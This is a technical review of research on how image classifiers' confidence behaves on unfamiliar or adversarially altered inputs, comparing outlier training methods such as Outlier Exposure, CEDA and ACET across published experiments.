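| Experiment | Training outliers | Result of low-confidence training on [−50, 50]² | Result with an extra class |
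|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 100 from [−50, 50]² | overconfident near the classes | not reported |
| Lee and colleagues | 100 from [−20, 20]² | confident only on the classes | not reported |
| Vernekar and colleagues | close to the edge of the data | highly confident at many distant points | distant points rejected |
| Vernekar and colleagues | spread over [−50, 50]² | classes and outliers well separated | classes and outliers well separated |

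### What could explain the disagreement

Neither team reports running the other's set-up, so what follows is inference.

The most likely cause is how far the outliers extend. Lee and colleagues' outliers fill a square out to 20, while Vernekar and colleagues' outliers stay near the data. A wide spread of outliers constrains the network's slope much more than a narrow band does. For two classes, the penalty on an outlier where one class leads by a small amount z is about z²/8. If the lead rises by s per unit of distance across a band of outliers L units wide, passing through zero in the middle, the average penalty is about s²L²/96. A slope of 0.15 gives an average penalty of 0.0002 when the band is 1 unit wide and 0.023 when it is 10 units wide, a hundred times as much.

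If the network stays linear and one class's logit lead over the other grows by 0.15 per unit, confidence rises from an even split to 99% in about 31 units. In Vernekar and colleagues' set-up, the outer edge of the right-hand class is 37 units from the side of the test square. A network could therefore fit a narrow band of outliers almost perfectly and still become nearly certain inside the square. For Lee and colleagues' map to keep its middle colour from 20 to 50, the lead must grow by no more than about 0.046 per unit. Outliers spread over 10 units or more would push the slope down towards that value.

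The two sets of outliers may also have covered different directions. If Vernekar and colleagues' outliers formed a ring of radius 4 around each class, the rings would cover only about 94 of the 360 degrees as seen from the midpoint between the classes, while points scattered over a square cover all 360. A closer comparison is impossible because Lee and colleagues do not state where their class centres lie.

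Chance may also have affected the results. The slopes beyond the outliers depend on the random starting weights and the path that training takes, and neither team reports repeating a run with new starting weights. Vernekar and colleagues saw the same failure across several network designs, so chance is a poor explanation of their result. Lee and colleagues show only one map for each square, so their result could be due to chance. To find out, one could repeat the [−20, 20]² training many times and count how often the large square stays in the middle colour.

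The broad middle colour could explain some of the difference, since a confidence of 0.75 would count as low on that map, but it can't explain points where a network is nearly certain.

Even if Lee and colleagues' map is typical, it stops at 50. A network whose lead is zero at 20 and grows by 0.04 per unit would look successful on that map but reach 99% confidence at a distance of about 135. Low confidence throughout a finite square is therefore compatible with the theorem. Taken literally, however, the propagation hypothesis covers the entire outside space, which contradicts the theorem unless training happens to produce the identical rows that the theorem excludes. In a follow-up paper, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) call the hypothesis unrealistic.

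### The same network seen from further away

Rashid and colleagues trained networks on a synthetic two-class dataset in the plane. They plotted each network's confidence in a close view and a zoomed-out view, using darker green for higher confidence. The ordinary network is confident everywhere except near the line between the classes. In the close view, the network trained with Outlier Exposure becomes less confident farther from the data, but the zoomed-out view shows that its confidence is high again far away, as the theorem predicts. The close view alone might well lead a reader to agree with Lee and colleagues.

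This figure illustrates one dataset and doesn't measure how often the rise occurs or at what distance. It does show that the result depends on where the map ends.

In a second figure, for a classifier with a single input coordinate, the logits of the ordinary classes keep growing with distance from the data. Rashid and colleagues' redesigned extra logit, which they trained on uniform noise, grows larger than these on both sides of the data, so the classifier assigns distant inputs to the extra class. The figure does not show that a plain extra class would do the same.

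### Generators that trace only part of the edge

The extra class that Vernekar and colleagues added worked in two dimensions because they could place outliers around the data by hand. Nobody can do that for photographs, so Lee and colleagues trained a generator to produce outliers.

Their generator is a variant of a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator network turns random numbers into samples while a discriminator network learns to tell those samples from real data, and each improves by competing with the other. Lee and colleagues add a loss term that rewards the generator for samples where the classifier assigns nearly equal probabilities to all classes. The GAN part of the loss pulls samples towards the data and the new term pulls them towards regions of low confidence, so the two should balance at the edge of the data.

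In Lee and colleagues' demonstration with two Gaussian classes, the generated samples settled around the edge of the data. But they had already trained the classifier to have low confidence on outliers drawn from [−10, 10]², and they kept it fixed while the generator learned. Vernekar and colleagues object that the classifier had already learned what the generator was supposed to teach it. A developer who had outliers all around the data would have little need for a generator.

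They repeated the experiment without that head start, training the classifier and the generator together from the beginning. After much tuning, the generator's samples lay near the data but covered only part of its edge and varied little. Vernekar and colleagues point out that the loss doesn't require more than this. A generator satisfies both terms even if all its samples fall in one patch near the data where the classifier is unsure.

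The follow-up paper reports the same failure in three dimensions, with two classes on opposite parts of a sphere's surface, and predicts that the problem will get worse as dimensions are added. This is plausible, but a generator does not need to cover the whole edge to be useful. Lee and colleagues' joint training improved the detection of unfamiliar images. They also tried a term that pushes the samples apart. It usually helped a little, but they left it optional because it complicated training.

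Sricharan and Srivastava instead train the generator to find samples that differ from the training data but that the classifier labels confidently. The classifier then learns low confidence on those samples, which can lie well beyond the edge of the data. When trained on handwritten letters, their generator drew fragments, while Lee and colleagues' generator drew whole characters. With CIFAR-10 as the labelled data, their method's AUROC was about 12% higher than Lee and colleagues', averaged over three outlier collections. In an unbounded input space, though, the search could continue indefinitely, because the theorem implies that there is nearly always another confident point further out.

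### What two dimensions cannot show

Lee and colleagues would have needed 625 outliers instead of 100 to keep the same density in a square 2.5 times as wide, because its area is 2.5² = 6.25 times as large. Any computer can handle 625 points. But an MNIST image has 784 pixels, and in 784 dimensions the same widening would take 2.5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10³¹², times as many outliers, far more than any dataset could contain.

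Outliers spread evenly over the whole box are also arranged differently in 784 dimensions. In the plane, 16% of the points from the large square fall in the small one, but in 784 dimensions practically none do. Almost every point drawn from [−50, 50] in each coordinate lies between about 770 and 850 units from the centre, so the outliers form a distant shell with the data in an empty middle. The arrangement in which both of Vernekar and colleagues' methods worked therefore can't be achieved with 784 pixels.

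Outliers placed close to the data don't have to fill the whole space, but they still have to cover every direction around the data. In the plane, six evenly spaced outliers are enough to put one within 30 degrees of every direction. In 784 dimensions, this takes at least 2⁷⁸⁴ outliers, or about 10²³⁶. A ring of outliers can therefore look complete on a two-dimensional map even though a similar arrangement for images would leave almost every direction uncovered.

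These counts could be too pessimistic, because a network extends what it has fitted at one outlier to the area around it, and real images occupy only a tiny part of the pixel space. Vernekar and colleagues build on the second point in a follow-up paper. They train a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a few numbers and reconstructs it from them, given its class. For MNIST it uses 8 numbers, so its reconstructions lie on an 8-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional pixel space, which leaves 776 directions perpendicular to the surface. They make some outliers by moving training images a short way in random perpendicular directions, and others by reconstructing images from numbers at the edge of each class.

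Covering all 776 directions around every training image would take a lot of computation. Vernekar and colleagues trained an extra class on outliers and found that "only a few" were enough, though they gave no number. In one test, they used random points on a sphere around the origin, as far out as the most distant training image. With the detector set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, it accepted none of these points for MNIST and 0.6% for Fashion-MNIST. Lee and colleagues' method accepted 21.6% and 99.3%, respectively.

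The comparison changes both the source of the outliers and the way the network learns from them, so it can't show which matters more. The sphere is also no further from the origin than the data, at most 28 units with pixel values between 0 and 1, so the test doesn't cover scaled inputs. *Out-of-distribution Detection and Generation using Soft Brownian Offset Sampling and Autoencoders* (2021) says that image size limits the method, because variational autoencoders generate large images poorly and computing the perpendicular directions for a whole dataset takes a lot of computation. Vernekar and colleagues tested only greyscale images and left CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for later work.

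## How confident ordinary image classifiers are on unfamiliar inputs

On a two-dimensional map of inputs, a network without low-confidence training is confident almost everywhere except near the line between its classes. Ordinary photograph classifiers are less extreme, and their confidence often falls on unfamiliar pictures even without training on outliers. A test of how far low-confidence training reaches has to subtract this fall to measure the training's own effect.

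### Drift towards the class frequencies

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, proposed that when inputs have many coordinates, a network's outputs drift towards a constant as the inputs become less like the training data. The constant is the single prediction that gives the lowest average training loss. With cross-entropy loss, it assigns each class its frequency among the training labels, so a classifier trained on ten equally common classes would drift towards a probability of 0.10 for each, the lowest possible confidence.

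The drift is less helpful when classes are unequal. If 90% of the scans in a medical training set are healthy, a network that drifts all the way to the training proportions gives an unfamiliar scan a 0.9 probability of being healthy. Low-confidence training would push that probability towards 0.5.

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested each on a shifted version of the same task:

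| Training data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | the same classes with synthetic corruptions such as noise |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | sketches and other artistic renditions |
| product photographs (OfficeHome) | clip art, paintings and everyday photographs |
| two sets of broad object categories (BREEDS) | subtypes absent from training |
| Amazon reviews | reviews by other users |
| skin images | patients from other countries |
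| faces labelled by age | blurred faces |

The image networks were all convolutional. The only transformer was DistilBERT, a language model, on the reviews.

To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a small model to distinguish it from the training set. The score is the average probability that this model gives to the right answer, which ranges from 0.5 for indistinguishable sets to 1 for perfectly distinguishable ones. For classifiers, they used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far predictions were from the constant prediction. With ten equally common classes, this divergence is 0 for an even split and 2.30 for a completely certain prediction.

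Over five training runs per dataset, outputs were generally closer to the constant on less familiar test sets. This also held for networks that predict a number together with its uncertainty. Their predicted uncertainty grew as the test sets became less familiar, so the move toward the constant is not just the result of all outputs getting smaller.

The distance measure can make the fall in confidence look larger than it is. If the top class has a probability of 0.99 and the other nine classes share the rest equally, the divergence is 2.22. If the top probability drops to 0.90, the divergence is 1.76, a fifth lower, though a user would still call the prediction confident.

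The tests also provide little evidence about inputs that belong to no class, because every shifted input still has a correct label. A network that becomes unsure about a sketch of a dog has lost some ability to recognise dogs. For the Amazon reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only the shifted examples that the network misclassified, which alone probably lowered its average confidence.

### Why the features weaken

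Kang and colleagues compared the size of Wφ, a layer's incoming features φ multiplied by its weight matrix W, on shifted and training inputs. The shifted inputs were rotated digits for an MNIST network and noisy images for a CIFAR-10 network. In the later layers, Wφ shrank as the shift grew, and the effect was stronger in deeper layers.

The shrinkage appears to occur because a trained weight matrix responds strongly to only a few directions in feature space, and features of shifted images lie less along these directions than features of training images do. The weights then contribute less to the output, and the bias terms, which are the same for every input, determine most of it. When Kang and colleagues zeroed the input to one of the final layers, leaving only the biases, the output was close to the best constant prediction.

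They found the same pattern in a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and in small networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither. This counts against Rocha and colleagues' claim that normalisation layers partly cause the drift. Their appeal to softmax is also incomplete, because keeping probabilities between 0 and 1 allows complete certainty as easily as an even split.

Kang and colleagues also analysed deep ReLU networks with two classes, no bias terms before the last layer, and inputs of length at most 1. Training such a network by gradient descent with tiny steps favours small weights that still separate the classes by a margin. In deep and wide networks, each weight matrix then passes on roughly one direction of its input. They prove that if the features at any layer have only a small component along a particular direction, the final output is small too. They hypothesise, but do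 not prove, that unfamiliar inputs have such features, and their measurements fit this hypothesis.

They prove that the bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training points closest to the decision boundary. If these points have the same mix of classes as the whole training set, the bias approximates the best constant.

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. Adversarial digits, which an optimiser had altered to fool an MNIST classifier, produced larger features than ordinary digits in every layer, and the predictions moved away from the constant. Faces with impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, also produced larger features in an age-estimation network, and it predicted higher ages. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Its predictions for blurred faces moved towards the constant,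 as expected. A very unfamiliar input can therefore still contain a lot of what the network responds to.

### Why two-dimensional plots mislead

In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) set out to explain why softmax confidence detects unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC between 75% and 99% in published comparisons. Methods designed for the purpose usually add only 1 to 5 points. Researchers often write that softmax confidence cannot reveal unfamiliar inputs, but then its AUROC should be 50%.

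Pearce and colleagues' explanation has two parts. One is the arrangement of the last layer's weight vectors, one for each class. In trained networks, these vectors have similar lengths and point away from each other at nearly equal angles, which leaves a large area of low confidence between the classes. Pearce and colleagues trained small networks on three MNIST digits with the last layer frozen in different arrangements, and used Fashion-MNIST as the outliers. Every network was over 99% accurate. The AUROC was 98.9% for the even arrangement, 98.6% when the network learned its own, and 70% to 74% for three uneven ones.

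The other part is that a deep network filters its input. Its layers extract the patterns that distinguish the training classes, and an unfamiliar picture contains few of these or has them in odd combinations. The last feature vector z is then shorter and points less clearly towards any class. Pearce and colleagues combine both effects in a simplified formula, shown here for weight vectors of length 1:

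confidence ≈ 1 / (1 + (K − 1)·exp(−‖z‖·(1/(K − 1) + cos θ)))

Here ‖z‖ is the length of z and θ is its angle to the nearest class's weight vector. At length zero the confidence is 1/K. In the three-digit network, a typical digit had a length of 9 and a cosine of 0.65, which gives a confidence of 0.9999. One clothing image had a length of 1.3 and a cosine of 0.23, which gives 0.56. The network's actual confidence on that image was 0.61.

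A network with two input coordinates has almost nothing to filter, so the features in its last layer are simple transformations of the input. Depth also seems to matter. When Pearce and colleagues added convolutional layers to networks trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, accuracy soon levelled off while the AUROC for detecting the other dataset kept improving.

The filter can also fail on images. A Fashion-MNIST network with ankle boots among its three classes consistently classified handwritten digits as boots, with a confidence of about 1.0. Pearce and colleagues call this feature overlap, because the network maps the digits and the boots to the same place in its last layer.

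To see how common each failure is, they trained a ResNet-18 on each of five datasets and used the other four as outliers. Scoring images by the entropy of the softmax output gave an average AUROC of 88.4%. A density model, which measures how close an image's last-layer features lie to those of the training data, reached 92.6%. They attribute this 4.2-point gap to ambiguity between classes and to softmax extrapolating with high confidence beyond the training features, and the remaining 7.4 points below a perfect score to feature overlap. Extrapolation would therefore account for at most about a third of the softmax score's total shortfall.

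### Large ImageNet classifiers

Recent tests on larger networks are less encouraging. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested 44 ImageNet networks on five outlier families, setting each threshold so that 95% of ImageNet images passed. On average, 52.7% of the outliers passed too when confidence was the score. The share ranged from 27% for the most accurate network to 72% for a ResNet-50. It also varied greatly between families:

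| Outliers accepted by confidence | ConvNeXtV2-B | SwinV2-B | DeiT3-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | 8.7% | 21.1% | 32.9% |
| OpenImages-O (varied photographs) | 24.6% | 32.5% | 46.5% |
| NINCO (varied, cleaned of ImageNet classes) | 41.4% | 48.2% | 61.0% |
| Textures | 47.4% | 51.7% | 66.0% |
| SSB-hard (classes similar to ImageNet's) | 60.1% | 63.8% | 73.2% |

All three networks are 87% to 88% accurate on ImageNet, so accuracy does not explain the differences between the columns. Müller and Hein note that most of these families contain some pictures of ImageNet classes, which makes the error rates look worse than they are.

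Using confidence and similar scores, the 14 ImageNet networks in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* accepted over 60% of outliers on average. On striped textures, detection was close to chance. The paper's explanation is that a classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes. An airplane may have features that a cat-and-dog classifier associates with dogs, and nothing in training discourages a confident answer. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another did even worse, accepting over 92% of examples from two other datasets. However, one of these datasets, SNLI, uses the same three labels as the training data, so confidence on its examples may be justified.

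These error rates do not directly contradict the drift, because they measure ranking. An outlier can pass the threshold with much lower confidence than a typical ImageNet image.

Müller and Hein dispute part of the mechanism. They write that the tendency of outliers to have shorter feature vectors does "not hold generally", and that earlier evidence came mostly from simple, heavily over-trained networks. In a SwinV2 network, feature length varied so much between ImageNet classes that it was a poor guide to whether an image was unfamiliar. Still, many of the outliers there had short feature vectors, as did plain black and single-colour images in their analysis.

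A smaller experiment in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) supports the original finding. In a CIFAR-10 classifier with only two final features, the feature vectors of SVHN house-number images clustered near the origin. It therefore seems common for outliers to have shorter feature vectors, though the strength of this tendency appears to depend on the network and the type of outlier.

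### Unfamiliar images and magnified images

The drift towards low confidence is compatible with the theorem that confidence tends to 1 along almost every ray, because the two concern different changes to the input. Replacing a digit with a coat changes the pattern, and the network may extract weaker features from it. Multiplying the coat's pixel values by a large number keeps the pattern and strengthens the features the network extracts.

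Pearce and colleagues' formula covers both changes. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the length of z by the same number and leaves its direction unchanged. The formula gave a confidence of 0.56 for the clothing image whose z had a length of 1.3. Making that image ten times brighter raises the length to 13 and the confidence to 0.9998. Pearce and colleagues argue that such inputs are a poor model of unfamiliar images, since pixel values have an upper limit, and ask whether a brighter digit should count as an outlier.

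When an unfamiliar image produces weak features, it has to be scaled up further before the network's confidence approaches the 100% that the theorem predicts. If the features are a tenth as strong as usual when they reach the last layer, the winning class's lead grows about a tenth as fast along the ray, and the network reaches near-100% confidence at about ten times the scale.

The networks in Kang and colleagues' theory behave the same way. Their output, apart from the final bias, grows in proportion to the input, so an output of 0.02 becomes 20 when the input is a thousand times larger. The analysis excludes this case by restricting inputs to a length of at most 1. The unfamiliarity score doesn't separate the two cases either, because noise multiplied by 10,000 would be perfectly distinguishable from photographs and score close to 1, yet a ReLU network may be certain about it.

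### Separating learned from ordinary low confidence

Low confidence on an unseen outlier family shows that low-confidence training reached that family only if the same network, trained without outliers, is more confident on it. Suppose a ten-class network has a mean maximum confidence of 0.20 on both textures and house numbers after low-confidence training. If the same network trained without outliers scores 0.25 on textures and 0.85 on house numbers, low-confidence training removed a third of the excess over 0.10, the lowest possible value with ten classes, on textures and 87% on house numbers. This difference can't be seen from the two scores of 0.20 alone.

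If a classifier's confidence on a family of unfamiliar inputs is already near 1/K without outlier training, that family is a weak test of how far the training's effect reaches, because confidence has little room to fall. The family can still reveal harm if training raises confidence.

The network trained without outliers also needs the same architecture, depth and pre-training as the one trained with them. Pearce and colleagues reached an average AUROC of 99.5% by fine-tuning a network pre-trained on ImageNet, without any training outliers. If a study trains a pre-trained network on outliers and compares it with one trained from scratch, an improvement that seems to come from the outliers could be due to the pre-training.

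A comparison requires several training runs on each side. For the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the standard error of the average AUROC over five runs was 1.1 points, which implies that single runs typically differ from the average by about 2.5 points. A 2-point improvement between two single runs could easily be due to chance.

Networks with an extra output for abstaining also need a control trained without outliers. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible answer: +1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. As noise in the test images increased, the networks' predictions approached these values and they abstained more often, although they had never trained on an outlier.

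## Classifiers trained on noise, tested on unseen images and on altered noise

Hein and colleagues trained image classifiers to have low confidence on noise. They compared these with classifiers that had the same architecture and settings but were trained without outliers, which separates the effect of training on noise from the low confidence that ordinary training produces anyway. In a harsher test, they used an optimiser to alter each noise image to make the classifier as confident as possible.

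### How the networks learned from noise

Half of every training batch was noise, made from shuffled training images and uniformly random pixels. Hein and colleagues blurred the noise with a Gaussian filter 1 to 2.5 pixels wide. The blur turned pure speckle into soft light and dark patches, which photographs also have.

Three networks were trained on each of MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. One had ordinary training, one used CEDA, which penalises confidence on noise images, and one used ACET, which penalises confidence on altered versions of those images. ACET alters a noise image in 40 steps, each of which moves every pixel by 0.0075 in the direction that raises the confidence. No pixel may end up more than 0.3 from its starting value, which is the furthest that 40 steps can move it.

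A training step with ACET takes about 21 times as many passes through the network as one with CEDA, because each of the 40 steps needs a forward and a backward pass. Neither method raised the test error much. On CIFAR-10 the error was 8.87% for both the ordinary network and CEDA, and 8.44% for ACET. The largest increase was on CIFAR-100, from 31.97% to 32.74% with CEDA.

### Low confidence on unseen images

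The table shows mean maximum confidence, whose lowest possible value is 0.10 for ten classes and 0.01 for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. The last column shows what fraction of the ordinary network's excess over that minimum ACET removed.

| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary | CEDA | ACET | Excess removed by ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | noise from the training recipe | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 100% |
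| CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 | 77% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 | −1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet without similar classes | 0.757 | 0.749 | 0.744 | 2% |
| SVHN | LSUN classrooms | 0.722 | 0.364 | 0.148 | 92% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.732 | 0.551 | 0.435 | 47% |
| MNIST | grey CIFAR-10 | 0.492 | 0.105 | 0.101 | 100% |
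| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.654 | 0.373 | 0.239 | 75% |
| MNIST | EMNIST letters | 0.821 | 0.787 | 0.752 | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN house numbers | 0.570 | 0.290 | 0.234 | 60% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.560 | 0.547 | 0.530 | 5% |

The test noise was generated the same way as the training noise, so the 0.100 on noise is not evidence that low confidence reaches beyond the training outliers. The evidence for that comes from the other rows, whose images no network saw in training.

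Training on noise greatly lowered confidence on some kinds of unseen images but hardly changed it on others. The CIFAR-10 classifier became much less confident on house numbers, but its confidence barely changed on CIFAR-100 pictures, classrooms and ImageNet photographs. The MNIST classifier lost nearly all its excess confidence on grey photographs but only a tenth of it on handwritten letters.

The outcome depends on the classifier's own task. On classroom photographs, confidence fell from 0.722 to 0.148 in the SVHN classifier but rose slightly, from 0.738 to 0.745, in the CIFAR-10 classifier, although both are ResNets that learned from noise made in the same way. The SVHN classifier only has to respond to the strokes of digits in house numbers, and classrooms contain few of these. The CIFAR-10 classifier has to be confident on pictures full of edges, surfaces and shadows, which classrooms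 also contain. Blurred noise has almost none of these features, so a network can learn to be unsure about noise without changing how it responds to the contents of photographs.

This explanation goes a little further than Hein and colleagues, who say only that confidence is harder to lower on images that are structured like the training images. Shared classes can't be the main reason, because Hein and colleagues removed the classes that resemble CIFAR-10's from their ImageNet test set, and the network's confidence on the remaining pictures still fell by only 0.013.

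A good digit classifier should be more than 10% confident on some letters, because a handwritten "o" or "i" can look exactly like a 0 or a 1. Hein and colleagues looked at the images of "a", "b", "c" and "d" that received the highest confidence, and these resembled digits. Grey photographs are a cleaner test because none of them looks like a digit. The ordinary network gave individual photographs up to 99.60% confidence, and the ACET network gave at most 40.41%.

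AUROC, which measures ranking, shows the same split. With ACET, the CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC rose from 0.850 to 0.981 against house numbers but fell from 0.872 to 0.858 against classrooms. Hein and colleagues report no spread over repeated training runs, so a change as small as the one on classrooms could easily be due to chance, but the fall in confidence on house numbers, from 0.800 to 0.263, is too large for that.

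### Confident inputs next to the training noise

For the harsher test, the optimiser started from fresh noise images and could again change each pixel by up to 0.3, but it took 200 steps instead of the 40 that ACET uses in training. Mean maximum confidence on the altered images was as follows:

| Trained on | Ordinary | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.000 | 0.102 | 0.162 |
| SVHN | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.101 |
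| CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.013 |

The CEDA networks had the minimum possible confidence on the unaltered noise, 0.100 for ten classes and 0.010 for a hundred. But for three of the four networks, small changes to nearly every noise image could raise the confidence to almost 1.

A simplified calculation shows how both can be true. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. Suppose that a classifier gives all ten classes equal scores on some noise image, and that one class's lead over the others changes by 0.01 for each unit of change in any pixel value, rising with some values and falling with others. If an optimiser moves every value by 0.3 in the direction that increases the lead, the lead becomes 0.3 × 0.01 × 3,072 = 9.2, and the confidence is 99.9%. If each value instead moves by 0.3 up or down at random, most of the changes cancel, so the lead is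 typically about 0.17 and the confidence about 12%.

Random sampling therefore almost never finds the confident neighbour. Training on sampled noise corrects little, because the network's confidence is already close to the minimum at many of the sampled points. More samples of the same kind would help very slowly, because only one direction among thousands leads to the confident neighbour. ACET searches for that direction at every training step, so it applies the penalty where the network is most confident.

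The MNIST network is an exception, since sampled noise was enough to protect it. Its images have only 784 pixels, and in the same calculation the lead would reach 2.4 and the confidence 54%. The small number of pixels may be part of the reason, but not all of it, because the ordinary MNIST network still reached 1.000. ACET did slightly worse than CEDA on MNIST, with 0.162 against 0.102, and Hein and colleagues do not explain why.

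The averages for ACET also don't show a few failures. On CIFAR-100, according to Hein and colleagues, the search either reached full confidence or did not raise the confidence at all. A threshold that accepts 95% of the CIFAR-100 test images also accepted 0.3% of the altered noise. If 3 images in 1,000 have a neighbour with a confidence of 1 and the others stay at 0.01, the average is 0.013, as in the table. So the ACET network probably still had fully confident points next to a few noise images.

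ACET also lowered confidence on altered images of the networks' own classes, which Hein and colleagues call partly unexpected. They changed test images by up to 0.1 per pixel, or 0.3 for MNIST, to fool each network. On these images, ACET reduced mean confidence from the ordinary network's 1.000 to 0.633 for CIFAR-10, and from 1.000 to 0.369 for SVHN. CEDA made almost no difference, with mean confidences of 1.000 for CIFAR-10 and 0.995 for SVHN. ACET altered only noise during training, so searching for confident points near noise seems to have made the network less sensitive to small changes near real images too. A confidence of 0.633 is still far above 0.10, and many altered images would pass as genuine.

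### Other radii, starting points and searches

The ACET figure of 0.112 for CIFAR-10 comes from a search that began at blurred noise, stayed within 0.3 per pixel and took 200 steps. A longer search might find more confident points within the same limit, and a search from other images might find them elsewhere. The figure also doesn't cover inputs scaled outside the valid pixel range.

The boxes around the training noise cover very little of the space of valid images. Each box spans at most 0.6 of the range of every pixel value, so for CIFAR-10 it holds at most 0.6³⁰⁷² of the volume, or about 10⁻⁶⁸¹. A hundred passes through 50,000 training images use five million noise images, whose boxes together cover less than one part in 10⁶⁷⁴. The ACET network's low confidence on fresh noise must therefore come from generalisation beyond the boxes it trained on, and this generalisation may not extend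 to other kinds of input.

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, ran a stronger search over a different region. They trained ACET networks around unblurred uniform noise, again with a limit of 0.3 per pixel. They then searched around 200 uniform noise images in a larger region, chosen because another of their designs guarantees low confidence there. Each search took 500 steps from each of 50 random starting points.

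Meinke and Hein measured distance so that a change counted for less in directions where the training images vary, so the region was not a box. For photographs, this probably means that broad changes in light and colour added little to the distance and pixel-sized speckle added a lot. The search could therefore move a long way from the original noise. They checked that none of the regions contained a training or test image.

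A search counted as successful if it found an input with higher confidence than the network's median on its own test images. This is a strict standard, since half of those test images don't meet it.

| ACET network trained on | Searches that found a confident input |
|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.5% |

Meinke and Hein attribute the failures to the shapes of the two regions, which overlap little. The result therefore shows that ACET's protection can stop soon after the training boxes end, even when the search starts from the kind of noise the network trained on. It doesn't show that ACET fails within 0.3 of its noise. The protection also depends on the images used in training. When Meinke and Hein trained ACET around photographs from the web instead of noise, the same search succeeded in at most 3.5% of cases on any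 dataset.

### From one kind of noise to another

In several experiments, changing how the noise was generated made a large difference, which suggests that training on noise had not taught the networks to be unsure about everything unfamiliar.

Hendrycks and colleagues tried using images distorted with noise as training outliers. They report that the classifier "quickly memorized this statistical pattern" and detected new outliers no better than before. They give no numbers and describe only one attempt, so the finding shows that such training can fail, not that it always does. Their explanation is plausible, because added noise gives a picture a characteristic grain, and a network can learn to lower its confidence when it detects that grain without learning anything about the objects in the picture. It may then stay confident on outliers that lack the grain, such as pictures of house numbers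 and classrooms.

Hein and colleagues blurred their noise, which removes its grain and may be why low confidence extended to some real images in their experiments. The results of Meinke and Hein fit this idea. Their CIFAR-10 ACET network, trained on unblurred noise, had an AUROC of 82.8% against house numbers, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary network. It also did worse than the ordinary network on CIFAR-100 pictures, classrooms, ImageNet photographs and blurred noise, where its AUROC was 91.2% compared with 96.5%. It did better only on uniform noise, the kind it was trained on, with 100% compared with 96.8%.

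The effect varied between datasets. With CIFAR-100 as the labelled data, the same training raised the AUROC against house numbers from 78.8% to 84.6%, and with MNIST it raised the AUROC against letters from 89.2% to 93.5%. The comparison with Hein and colleagues is also imperfect, because Meinke and Hein's ordinary CIFAR-10 network already detected house numbers much better, with an AUROC of 95.8% compared with 85.0%, which left less room for improvement. Their noise-trained network also had a higher test error than the ordinary one, at 7.1% compared with 5.6%.

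A later experiment goes in the opposite direction, training on blurred noise and testing on unblurred noise. In *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2021) trained wide residual networks on blurred noise made from permuted training images. They used the cross-entropy penalty of Outlier Exposure and did not search for confident neighbours. They report FPR95, which here appears to be the share of outliers wrongly accepted.

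| Tested on | CIFAR-10 classifier, ordinary | CIFAR-10 classifier, noise-trained | CIFAR-100 classifier, ordinary | CIFAR-100 classifier, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers | 34.5% | 7.3% | not reported | not reported |
| LSUN classrooms | 53.3% | 49.0% | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| the other CIFAR dataset | 61.2% | 58.2% | 79.8% | 80.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST in colour format | 42.4% | 44.9% | 65.8% | 66.9% |
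| unblurred uniform noise | 87.7% | 26.7% | 97.6% | 73.3% |

Among real images, detection of house numbers improved greatly and detection of other photographs hardly changed, which is the pattern Hein and colleagues found with a different penalty and architecture. The new result is that, after training on blurred noise, the CIFAR-10 classifier still accepted more than a quarter of the unblurred noise images and the CIFAR-100 classifier almost three quarters.

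The averages that Kristiadi and colleagues report overstate how far low confidence spread beyond the training noise. For CIFAR-100, the average error fell from 81.0% to 60.1%, but that average includes blurred noise, which was used for training and apparently had an error of zero. On the three families of real images in the table, the average only fell from 75.9% to 75.7%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the two kinds of noise. For CIFAR-10, the average error on the four families of real images fell from 47.9% to 39.9%, mostly because of the improvement on house numbers.

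Low confidence spread more widely for a classifier of greyscale clothing. After training on blurred noise, it accepted 0.5% of grey photographs, down from 87.2%, 50.2% of handwritten letters, down from 73.6%, and 62.2% of handwritten digits, down from 73.5%. Again, the photographs are least like the labelled images, and their acceptance fell the most. Kristiadi and colleagues repeated only the predictions, not the training, so differences of two or three points between networks could be due to chance.

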